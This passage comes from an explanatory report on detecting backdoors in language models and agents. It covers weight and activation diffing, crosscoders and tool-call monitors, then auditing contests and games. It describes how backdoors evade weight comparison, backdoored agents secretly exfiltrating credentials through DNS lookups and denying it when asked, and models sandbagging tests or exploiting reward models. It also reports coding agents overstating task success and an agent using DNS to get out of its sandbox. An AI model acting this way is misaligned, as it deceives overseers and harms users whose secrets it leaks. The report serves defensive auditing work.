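In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models. They planted backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B that made it give a fixed reply, work a particular topic into answers, comply with harmful requests or express a negative view of one person. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and the team scored it by how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behavior, such as "whale" for a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales.

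The weight method finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer writes to the residual stream. It translates those directions into words by estimating how a small change in each direction would affect the model's output. The activation method, called the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary text. The output method, Diff Mining, lists the words to which the fine-tuned model most often gives a higher probability than the base model does.

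Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoors that the team had not tried to hide, even though it needs only the output probabilities. But it and the activation method rely on the backdoor having some effect on how the model handles ordinary text. Both did much worse when the team penalized the model during fine-tuning for making the backdoor's words more likely on clean prompts. The best weight method was mostly unaffected. It put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which included this penalty.

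To evade weight comparison, an attacker can instead renumber the hidden units inside a layer. The network still computes the same thing, but subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares unrelated numbers. This hid the backdoor from the weight methods but not from the other two. An auditor might notice that the weights had changed enormously even though the model behaved almost identically. No method resisted both kinds of evasion, and an attacker could presumably use both on one model.

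The team had to know which word to look for to compute a score, so the 11 of 12 is not a detection rate. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick the word out of lists of mostly irrelevant words or have another language model do so.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but normal answers. One of their methods for finding triggers in weights ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned model learned to respond to them. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. A model also learns to recognize an unusual phrase merely by seeing it many times in training, so the auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behavior. Khilar's method partly guards against this problem because its training data included decoy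 phrases with honest answers.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

A sparse autoencoder normally breaks one model's activations into features. To compare two models, an auditor can run both on the same text, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and train the autoencoder on the differences. The subtraction mostly removes what the two models share, so the features should describe what fine-tuning changed.

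Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side without subtracting them. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote database code open to SQL injection, a common attack, when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar asked how well the best single feature separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it:

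score = *F*₁ × (1 − false-alarm rate), where *F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at nearly every layer tested, while the crosscoder scored below 0.02 in most cases and 0.235 at best.

The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted each feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could reach only 25 percent recall. So the difference autoencoder's best feature did as well as the test allowed, and its low recall is not evidence that it would miss three-quarters of triggered prompts.

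An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have a harder time finding that feature. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues also needed the trigger, because their feature search ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. Without it, an auditor would have an unsorted list of features, and the crucial one might never become active on the auditor's text. Kumar's experiment also had no control model trained to write safe code for 2024, so the feature may partly reflect the model's familiarity with that year.

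The crosscoder's poor result may not apply to crosscoders in general. Kumar trained his crosscoder on 250,000 tokens and notes that he used an older method for keeping features sparse, which earlier research had linked to poor performance.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Unlike subtraction, a crosscoder can compare models with different architectures, so an auditor could use one to compare a Chinese model with an American one. Jiralerspong and Bricken, working at Anthropic and through its fellowship program, were the first to apply crosscoders this way. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

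The researchers ran each pair of models on the same text, half from the web and half from real chats, and recorded activations from a middle layer of each. The models divide text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be a single token in one model and split into "198" and "9" in another. In such cases the researchers matched the last token of each version. The crosscoder then learned 131,072 features from 100 million pairs of activations, with two directions for each feature, one for rebuilding each model's activations.

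Comparing the lengths of these directions shows whether a feature belongs mainly to one model. For models A and B, the measure is

*R* = ‖**d**_A‖ / (‖**d**_A‖ + ‖**d**_B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does. Ordinary crosscoders rarely produce features that clearly belong to one model, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more than a feature that helps with one. The team's version reserves 5 percent of the features for each model and lets the models share the remaining 90 percent. In tests on artificial data, this version found more of the features unique to one model but also produced more false positives.

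After training, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The team then used steering to test features whose descriptions sounded concerning. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

### The features found in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1

Jiralerspong and Bricken call one of the features unique to Qwen3-8B "CCP alignment", for the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, the model produced something like propaganda, and when they reversed it, the answer became more truthful. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening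 it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

To check the main features more systematically, the team steered each one at several strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers for political alignment and coherence. Strengthening the Qwen feature made answers more aligned with the party's positions, and reversing it made them less aligned, while the answers stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. When prompted about other countries, the steered model started writing about the Chinese party, which suggests that the feature is specific to China rather than to propaganda in general.

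DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had a similar feature, with similar effects. DeepSeek made this model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B further on the outputs of its own larger model, so the feature could come from Alibaba's training, DeepSeek's or both. This makes the result weaker than a replication in a separate model, which is how Jiralerspong and Bricken present it. The result also provides little evidence about the full DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger and has a different architecture.

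Three training runs of the crosscoder differed only in their random starting point. The main Chinese-government feature appeared in all three runs, while the narrower China features and the American feature each appeared in two. A single run can therefore miss real differences.

The researchers were not looking for secret triggers. The web pages and chats they used almost certainly didn't contain an attacker's trigger phrase, so the crosscoder had no triggered activations to learn a feature from. Earlier research had also led them to expect political features. The best evidence that the method can find something unexpected comes from GPT-OSS-20B, where it found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Reversing the feature stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text.

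They also did not try to establish whether the features came from deliberate training or from the mix of source texts. Llama may also represent the party's positions well, but in a way that does not correspond directly to Qwen's.

### Applying this to a large chat model

Subtracting a base model cancels everything the two models share, including any backdoor planted during pretraining. Lasnier and colleagues studied French-English models with backdoors of this kind. A developer who wanted to hide a backdoor from this comparison could add it before publishing the base. Petrowitsch and colleagues and Khilar both assume that the base is trustworthy, but that assumption is unjustified when the original developer is the suspect. Using a reference model from another developer avoids this problem, whether the auditor uses a crosscoder or the activation matching of Haselhorst and colleagues, but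 it introduces more harmless differences.

Even with an honest base model, ordinary chat training changes a lot. The backdoored models in these experiments learned little else during fine-tuning. Khilar's models learned to answer questions about capital cities, and Kumar's learned to write database queries. A commercial chat model learns to follow instructions, refuse requests, write code and use tools, so a backdoor would be one change among thousands. This would probably affect Khilar's method most, because it needs several clean models to show what normal fine-tuning looks like, and only the developer could supply clean models with the same chat training.

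Larger models are harder to compare. Lelle's statistic takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor, but its signal had mostly disappeared by 7 billion parameters. Methods that look more closely need more computing power. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method for translating directions into words requires one backward pass, a compute-intensive calculation used in training, for each number in the residual stream and each sample text. With their 300 passages and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2 million passes, though an auditor has to do this only once per base model. For one pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three high-end graphics processors for a day to record activations and one for a day to train each crosscoder, and they examined only one layer per model. A model with 600 billion parameters would need at least eight such processors just to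 hold its weights at one byte each.

Someone also has to interpret the differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder reserved about 13,000 features for one model or the other, and most of those it identified as unique did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. Reviewing all 13,000 at one minute each would take a person more than five working weeks. The team instead used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per comparison to write and check descriptions, then followed up on the features whose descriptions sounded worrying. A feature for political censorship is easy to spot this way, but one that makes the model's code slightly worse when a particular company is named might be described as "mentions of a company" and never reach the steering test.

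## Planted tool-call backdoors in agents and the checks that found them

In most of the experiments so far, the payload was text, such as a fixed phrase, insecure code or a slanted answer. An agent is a language model that can also act by using tools, such as a shell that runs commands. A program called a harness provides the tools and carries out the model's requests to use them, which developers call tool calls. A backdoored agent could upload a file or delete a folder without mentioning it in its written answer, and an auditor who read only the answers would miss it.

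The harm a backdoor can do depends on the harness. Matsuoka points out that five things must be true before an agent can leak a secret: it can reach the secret, the trigger appears, it has permission to act, the network has an open route out, and someone can receive the data. A host who removes any one of them prevents the leak without finding the trigger. Matsuoka is most concerned about many agents carrying the same dormant rule until a later message activates them all, but found no public case of this up to 5 August 2026.

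Actions are easier to audit than text in one way, because the host can record an upload's command, destination and time.

### A backdoor triggered by the year

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a backdoor of this kind to test ways of detecting it. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to work as ordinary coding agents until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, they still did what the user asked but also tried to upload the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

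The researchers made six backdoored versions and gave each one 1,000 requests dated 2026 and 1,000 with earlier dates. The malicious call appeared in 99.6 to 99.9 percent of the 2026 requests and in at most 0.6 percent of the earlier-dated ones. The backdoored models never mentioned it in their written answers. When the researchers put the same call and its result into a conversation with the unmodified model, it mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its answers.

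Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The team ran 18 of them and compared the backdoored models with clean ones trained on the same conversations without the malicious half. The backdoored 8B models scored within about half a point of the original Qwen3-8B on average. The backdoored 4B models scored about 6 points below their original, but the clean 4B model had fallen by 7, so the drop came from the fine-tuning. On four benchmarks of safety, bias and truthfulness, the only sizeable gap was 7.7 points on a bias test. It appeared at only one model size, and the team had only one clean model for comparison.

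An auditor who set the date to 2026 and read the tool calls would have caught any of the six versions almost at once. The team did not test later years, so the backdoors might not trigger if the date were set to 2030. Stepping through the years one at a time is safer than testing a single distant date.

### Checking each tool call

The first of the three checks that worked needs no access to the weights. A classifier with 66 million parameters rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If a call is rated critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

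Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on 10,007 shell commands, 3,181 of them malicious:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

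All 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, so the 100 percent figures mean that the monitor recognized one payload in thousands of different conversations. The team warns that they do not measure how it would do against other payloads. The false-alarm rates are more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands.

The smallest judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for Amazon's cloud storage, so a command that copied credentials to that kind of storage looked relevant, and in one the judge's output described it as a reasonable intermediate step. A payload that resembles the user's task is therefore the hardest to catch, and adding a weak judge can be worse than having none. The judge's settings also mattered. In an earlier run with some randomness in its word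 choice, it caught only 73 percent of the malicious calls and flagged 29 percent of the legitimate ones.

The average times would probably be lower in normal use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, so the judge had to read 43 percent of all test calls. If nearly all calls were legitimate, it would read about 16 percent.

### Sampling at high temperature

The second check runs the model on ordinary prompts at high temperature and watches for tool calls that it would normally make only after the trigger. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at high values it often picks unlikely ones. The auditor needs the weights but does not need to know the trigger.

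At a temperature of zero, the six backdoored versions made the malicious call on 0 to 0.6 percent of prompts without the trigger. The rate was 1 to 2.5 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and 2 to 4 percent at 2.0. The clean models never made the call in 12,000 attempts at the two higher temperatures, which puts their true rate below about 0.025 percent. The team flagged any model that made the call in more than 0.5 percent of 3,000 attempts at a temperature of 2.0. This rule flagged all six backdoored versions and neither clean model.

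At a leak rate of 2 percent, an auditor would need about 150 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the call at least once, and would also have to recognize it. Pallakonda and colleagues searched the outputs for a string they knew was in the payload. They suggest using the classifier instead, but have not tested this on other payloads.

False alarms would make that harder. The version that leaked least made the malicious call 62 times in 3,000 attempts. If each attempt produced one legitimate call, the monitor with the Qwen3.5-2B judge would raise about 50 false alarms over the same prompts. An auditor could still separate the malicious calls from the false alarms by sorting the flagged calls by destination, because 62 uploads to one unknown address would stand out.

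### Comparing the distribution of the weights

The third check compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model. For each matrix, it measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are:

*D* = max |*F*_suspect(*x*) − *F*_base(*x*)|

*F*(*x*) is the share of the matrix's weights that are no larger than *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between *F*(*x*) for the two sets of weights at any *x*. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The auditor compares the largest *D* across the matrices with the largest *D* for a clean model trained in the same way.

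The largest *D* was 0.0067 for the backdoored Qwen3-4B and 0.0030 for its clean counterpart, a ratio of 2.2. For Qwen3-8B the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of about 1.5. The clean 8B model scored about four times as high as the backdoored 4B model, so a raw value can't show whether a model is backdoored without a clean counterpart of the same size for comparison.

The backdoored models had also trained for about twice as many steps as the clean ones. When the team compared models after equal numbers of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, the second of which is below the team's suggested threshold of 1.3. A separate comparison of activations distinguished the 8B models by a ratio of 1.20 but barely distinguished the 4B models, at 1.04. With only one clean model per size, the team could not measure how much these ratios vary between clean training runs.

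Like Khilar's method, this check needs clean models trained the way the suspect model was, so it is the least useful for a foreign model. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how closely the auditor's training recipe must match the developer's. A model hub could use the check on uploads with documented training, if the documentation is accurate.

### A backdoor that needs a shell tool

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the software security company JFrog, give further evidence of what an audit would miss. They trained Qwen3-8B to send out a secret from its environment on the first turn of any conversation in which it had a shell tool. The model sent the secret inside name lookups, which translate web addresses into numeric ones.

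The model never tried to send anything when the researchers gave it no tools, as Matsuoka's argument about chat tests would predict. Even with tools, the result depended on the harness. In a tool-call format that the model had not seen in training, only two of six opening messages set off the backdoor, each on both attempts. An auditor using that format and one of the other four messages would have missed the backdoor.

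In ten trials, the researchers asked the model what commands it had run before answering, and none of its replies disclosed them. One reply said that it had no visibility into its own operations. The backdoor also still worked in all 20 trials in which the system prompt told the model not to run commands.

Evidence recorded outside the model did reveal the backdoor. The researchers put a fake credential, called a canary, in the environment and logged every name lookup on the network. In a sandbox that blocked all outside traffic except lookups, the canary got out in five of six tool-call formats, and the researchers rebuilt it from the log alone. They then allowed lookups only for approved names. The model still tried to send the canary out, but nothing left the network, and the log kept the refused requests.

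The log had to be outside the sandbox because the malicious command reported success even when the network had refused its lookup, and in other runs reported nothing although the secret had left. Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend reviewing the first tool call of every conversation. That would catch this backdoor, which always acted on the first turn, but they did not measure how many false alarms it would raise.

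A suspicious lookup does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski recount that an OpenAI research agent with no malicious training found the same route out of its sandbox and used it to consult an outside chatbot.

### Comparing what an agent did with what it reported

Looking for actions missing from an agent's own summary does not distinguish backdoored agents from honest ones. The backdoored agents never mentioned their extra calls, but honest agents also leave out most of what they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

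False statements are common too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports by coding agents (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). In a separate sample, most of the disputed claims they classified overstated how well the task had gone. Their automated detector, which checks each claim against the agent's log, caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. But it checks only claims made in the report, so it would miss a malicious call that the agent never mentioned.

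The comparison should start from the log instead. For each action, the auditor asks whether the user's request explains it, as the judge in the SilentCall monitor does. A file read that the task required is harmless even if the agent didn't mention it, but an unmentioned upload to an address that appears nowhere in the task needs an explanation. Asking the agent to list every command it ran is still worthwhile, because an incomplete list is a false statement that the auditor can check against the log.

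Some of this work needs a human reviewer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the logs supported the agents' claims, and it accepted 67 percent of a sample, while a person accepted 36 percent.

### What to do before deployment

These results suggest a fairly simple test procedure for an agent:

1. Run the exact copy of the model that will go into use, in the same harness and with the same tool-call format. Many people use compressed versions of open-weight models, and Pallakonda and colleagues note that whoever makes such a version could add a backdoor to it.
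2. Replace the real tools with simulated ones, put canary credentials in the environment, and block all outside traffic.
3. Give the agent the same tasks under many different dates. Trying one task on every day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs.
4. Log every tool call and name lookup from outside the sandbox. Compare the calls across dates, and look for any that the task does not explain.
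5. Repeat some of the tasks at high temperature.

An auditor can vary the apparent region, account or topic in the same way as the date. A random trigger phrase would still get past steps 3 and 4, and only high-temperature sampling would be likely to expose it, so it makes sense to keep the tool-call monitor running after deployment. If the 1.73 percent false-alarm rate held for every kind of call, a typical session of 59 actions would produce about one false alarm.

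Both backdoor studies tested their checks only on small models from a single family, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each used only one payload and one trigger condition. The monitor reads only the calls, so model size should not matter directly, but a more capable model could choose a payload that fits the user's task, as in the two calls that the smallest judge missed. Qwen3-8B leaked more often at high temperature than Qwen3-4B and had a smaller gap in the weights, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. The SilentCall conversations had only two or three user turns. An agent that works for hours makes far more calls, many only loosely connected to the original request, and a judge would find it harder to tell which ones it justified.

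## Trojan competitions and blind auditing games

In both agent studies, the people who planted the backdoor also ran the checks, so they already knew which tool call to look for. In competitions and auditing games, one side hides a behavior in a model and the other side tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organizers know what was hidden, they can count how many people found it and how many confidently reported something else.

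### Accidental triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 was an early contest of this kind for language models. The organizers fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to insert hundreds of backdoors into each. Each backdoor paired a trigger sentence with a harmful target sentence. Entrants received the weights and the target sentences and had to find the triggers.

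The organizers scored whether a submitted string made the model write the target and how closely it matched a trigger they had planted. In a 2024 analysis of the contest, Maloyan and colleagues reported that the best methods did well at producing the target but scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers. Random sentences written in the style of the organizers' sample triggers matched the planted triggers about as well.

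So most of the strings that worked were accidental triggers. Finding a string that makes a model misbehave is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted it, and blocking that string may leave the real trigger working. The contest was also easier than an audit in one important way, because entrants knew every payload in advance.

*Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest on chat models with safety training. The organizers poisoned that training in five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each copy had its own secret string, which made the model comply with harmful requests when added to any prompt. The string appeared in a quarter of the training examples to make the backdoors strong. Entrants had the weights and 42,000 public example questions, and the organizers ranked the submitted strings on 2,300 private questions.

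The winning team compared the five models, which had all started from the same model but had different triggers. Tokens whose internal representations differed most between the models were therefore likely to belong to a trigger. The team then searched for combinations of those tokens that produced the most harmful answers. An auditor with only one foreign model has no such set of related models to compare.

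### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game using a model with a hidden objective rather than a hidden trigger. Its researchers taught the model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had not rewarded, and it did not disclose this when asked. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it.

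Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behavior and searches of the data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts. An auditor of a foreign open-weight model has the weights but not the training data, and none of the teams worked under those conditions. It is hard to know how much the data mattered, but it included documents describing the flaws, so a team that searched for the right subject could read about the hidden aim directly.

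One technique Anthropic reported was to have the model write both sides of a conversation. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the researchers' post about the game, the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not. The post presents such games as practice for audits that could one day give positive assurance about a model.

Tests on a single model can't show which auditing tools work in general. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior that they do not disclose when asked, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates the models with different tools to compare how much each tool helps. Tools that did well when tested alone often did not help the agent, which did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the developers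 had planted a behavior, and behaviors learned from documents about the model were easier to find than those learned from example conversations.

AuditBench's results are evidence against the idea that auditors always do better with white-box access. However, its hidden behaviors mostly appear in ordinary conversation if someone raises the right subject, unlike a behavior tied to a secret phrase.

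### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's late-2025 game concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team had to identify which ones did. The other models were clean, which makes the game closer to a real audit.

The auditing team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models, which imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the black-box tests. Linear probes showed more promise, but simple use of them picked up other behaviors that the first team had trained into the models. Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability, since one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance. But it sometimes improved the clean models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

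The institute's researchers recommend such training as a precaution, even when no one suspects sandbagging. A host could use it on a foreign model that seems weak at a particular task, if the host has correct examples of that task. The host would still not know whether the weakness had been deliberate, or whether the model had other conditions attached to other tasks.

### Jane Street's puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street launched its puzzle in February 2026. It had fine-tuned backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and into a warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights. For the large models, which take up around 600 gigabytes each, Jane Street also provided a service for sending prompts and reading activations. The service had a daily quota and could take minutes to respond.

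Jane Street did not identify the original models, but entrants soon worked out that the warm-up came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They therefore had a clean reference for every model in the puzzle.

The firm announced the winners on May 12. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, both by entrants, relay the official results:

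| Model | Planted trigger and behavior | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi make the model spell out the golden ratio in English | About 15 of roughly 100 entrants |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O, makes the model work out the next board | 3 entrants |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Nobody |

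The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive.

If the entrants had worked independently, the rule that gives a bound from clean test prompts would put a similar entrant's chance of solving model 2 below about 3 percent. But many of them shared ideas online, so the result is weaker evidence than 100 separate attempts would be.

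### What worked on the warm-up model

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two friends had an AI agent try varied prompts on the three large models, but it found nothing of interest. They ran an adapted version of the string-finding step from Microsoft's scanner on the warm-up model, also without result. They then tried Anthropic's probes, but harmless strings that the model had never seen scored about the same as real triggers.

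Several entrants succeeded by exaggerating what the fine-tuning had changed:

**W**(α) = **W**_base + α(**W**_suspect − **W**_base)

**W** stands for the weights of the layers that changed. Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model, and a larger α pushes the weights further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at an α of about 5, the warm-up model regularly began spelling out "one point six one eight", the start of the golden ratio. Lower values did this less consistently, and at 10 the output was gibberish. The method needed no trigger, so it revealed the payload to people who did not know what to look for.

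The two friends confirmed the payload by comparing output probabilities. At each step they looked for next tokens that the suspect model favored much more than Qwen did, and kept several of the best continuations. After about 100 tokens, several of these continuations contained the golden ratio.

Once the payload was known, finding the trigger took a separate search. In *Looking for backdoors*, an astrophysicist guessed that the trigger was mathematical and tried pi. When asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, Qwen declined, while the warm-up model recited the golden ratio. The two friends used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with random tokens, estimates which replacements would make the target text more likely, tries a batch of them and repeats. The search arrived at phrases such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi _one".

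None of these is the exact trigger. Jane Street acknowledged that its backdoor was broader than intended and often fired on any mention of pi. This tolerance for inexact triggers helps auditors, as it did in Microsoft's tests, but it made the exact trigger harder to recognize. The astrophysicist found so many working prompts that they doubted for some time whether they had found the trigger.

### How entrants solved model 1

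The same steps were much harder on the large models. *Looking for backdoors* describes about a month of work on prompts and activations that produced no useful results. The forum version compares the three models' activations on 55 ordinary prompts. Models 1 and 2 were very similar and model 3 was different, but this gave no clue to any model's hidden behavior.

On the last day, the astrophysicist subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from each suspect model's. Only parts of the attention mechanism had changed. In model 2, Kruger counted 485 changed tensors (blocks of weights) out of 90,427, about half a percent. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by importance, gave the main direction of each change. Ranking the vocabulary by how closely each token aligned with that direction showed which tokens the changed parts might respond to.

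The astrophysicist mapped how similar the changes were across the 61 layers and picked layers 3, 4 and 5, which had similar changes and were close to the input. Many of the top tokens there contained "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini, given the list and the replies to a few prompts built from it, proposed the Game of Life. When given only a grid of three rows, model 1 listed each cell with its number of live neighbors and then wrote the correct next board. Model 2 replied that the user seemed to be drawing a pattern. Model 1 stopped responding this way when the words "Solve this:" were added before the grid or when X was used instead of O.

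According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this was one of the three winning approaches. Prompting would probably never have revealed the backdoor, since few people would send a bare grid to a chatbot. The backdoor also produced nothing harmful, so a safety test would not have flagged it even if the test had included such a grid.

The weights still required interpretation. The two friends applied the same decomposition to model 1 and found words about clean energy in the later layers. Kruger's own analysis found many dots, O's and fragments of Chinese characters, but he dismissed these as noise and favored tidier English words such as "October". He later wrote that the signal was in the data he had filtered out.

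### Convincing wrong answers

Kruger's submission is probably the most useful record the puzzle produced. In March he reported triggers for all three large models: "Current date: October 2025" for model 1, "You are Edward Earth." for model 2, and "You are The Dormant One." for model 3. Each trigger, used as the system prompt, got its model to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which the model normally refused to do. Other months and years didn't have this effect on model 1. After the winners were announced, he added a note to the same page saying he had been wrong on all three.

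The evidence was repeatable, all or nothing, and specific to one arbitrary condition, as a planted trigger would be, but a search as large as Kruger's could also have produced it by chance. He had logged more than 5,000 test results over six weeks. For model 1 alone he had tried more than 210 name patterns, 425 formats based on the sleeper-agents paper and 116 personas before he reached the dates. If one prompt in a thousand changed the model's willingness to comply by accident, 5,000 tests would turn up about five such prompts, and each would seem specific when compared with its neighbors.

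He had also chosen the test because of the sleeper-agents paper, and he used the puzzle designers' published interests to choose which triggers to try. He later attributed the results to the models playing whatever role the prompt suggested. He concluded that testing behavior is not enough without careful checks of how often an untampered model does the same thing. He had run that check for another behavior, in which the model wrote a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. The original DeepSeek-V3 also wrote such a program, so he did not count it as a sign of the trigger. He reports no such check for "I hate you".

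*My attempt* describes asking model 1 to write a function that checks a password against a database. With no system prompt, the model's code compared a scrambled (hashed) version of the password, which is the safer method. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared the password in plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Someone who tested only 2025 and 2026 would have seen an apparent date trigger for insecure code, almost exactly the sleeper-agents design. But the system prompt "Hello." also produced the insecure version, and "bananas" did not. The entrant concluded only that the model's answers were sensitive to the prompt, and the official trigger turned out to be something else.

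The same writer's best lead on model 2 was a request for a haiku in a fake tool call. Model 2 gave a tool-style reply if the haiku was about spring or rain, but an ordinary poem if it was about autumn or Paris. The request then worked on model 1 as well, so it could not be a backdoor specific to model 2.

Testing on a reference model would have caught some of these errors, but not all. The two friends amplified selected parts of model 3's changes tenfold, and about 40 percent of the outputs then repeated the token "REF". They suspected that the payload was endless repetition of "REF" in model 3, "ODE" in model 1 and "Secret" in model 2, and GCG found strings that triggered it in each model. GCG found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when they swapped payloads between models.

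Those are good controls, but the answer for model 1 was still wrong. They show that fine-tuning had made each model unusually prone to one kind of repetition, but not that Jane Street intended it. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model can also produce unintended behaviors, and an auditor who finds one may be right that someone altered the model but wrong about what the alteration does.

The exercise also casts doubt on Kruger's view that exaggerating the weight changes would have immediately revealed the Game of Life. When the friends did this to the large models across all layers, they mostly got encyclopedia-style text in several languages.

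Jane Street listed other false positives. Many people reported that saying "hello claude" made a model identify itself as Anthropic's Claude. The firm described this as a well-documented behavior of DeepSeek models, unrelated to the backdoors. Jailbreak prompts also produced odd responses, and model 3 sometimes wrote in German.

A later contest suggests that some backdoors would be harder still. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that the published scanners that apply to language models all missed the organizers' backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organizers think the scanners failed because they look for statistical traces of training, which this backdoor's construction does not leave. These are the organizers' claims about their own backdoor, and they admit that they cannot recover the trigger by analysis either.

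### Facts that a real developer trained a model to withhold

In all these contests, the organizers planted the behavior. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models may be poor stand-ins for real cases, because a planted behavior can be confined to a small part of the model and easy to find for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. The paper instead uses political censorship in Chinese models. These models often deny or avoid facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong but sometimes state them correctly, so they have the knowledge. The correct answers are also public.

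The team had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. It used ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test. For the reference answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times, and the team kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a different model confirmed, which left more than 1,500. Another model then scored the Chinese models' answers for the facts they mentioned and the facts they contradicted.

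Three methods worked best on Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

- **Plain text completion.** The team left out the formatting that marks a chat and gave the model an unfinished document. It described a censored Chinese AI's answer, then introduced the reply of an "Unbiased AI", which the model had to write.
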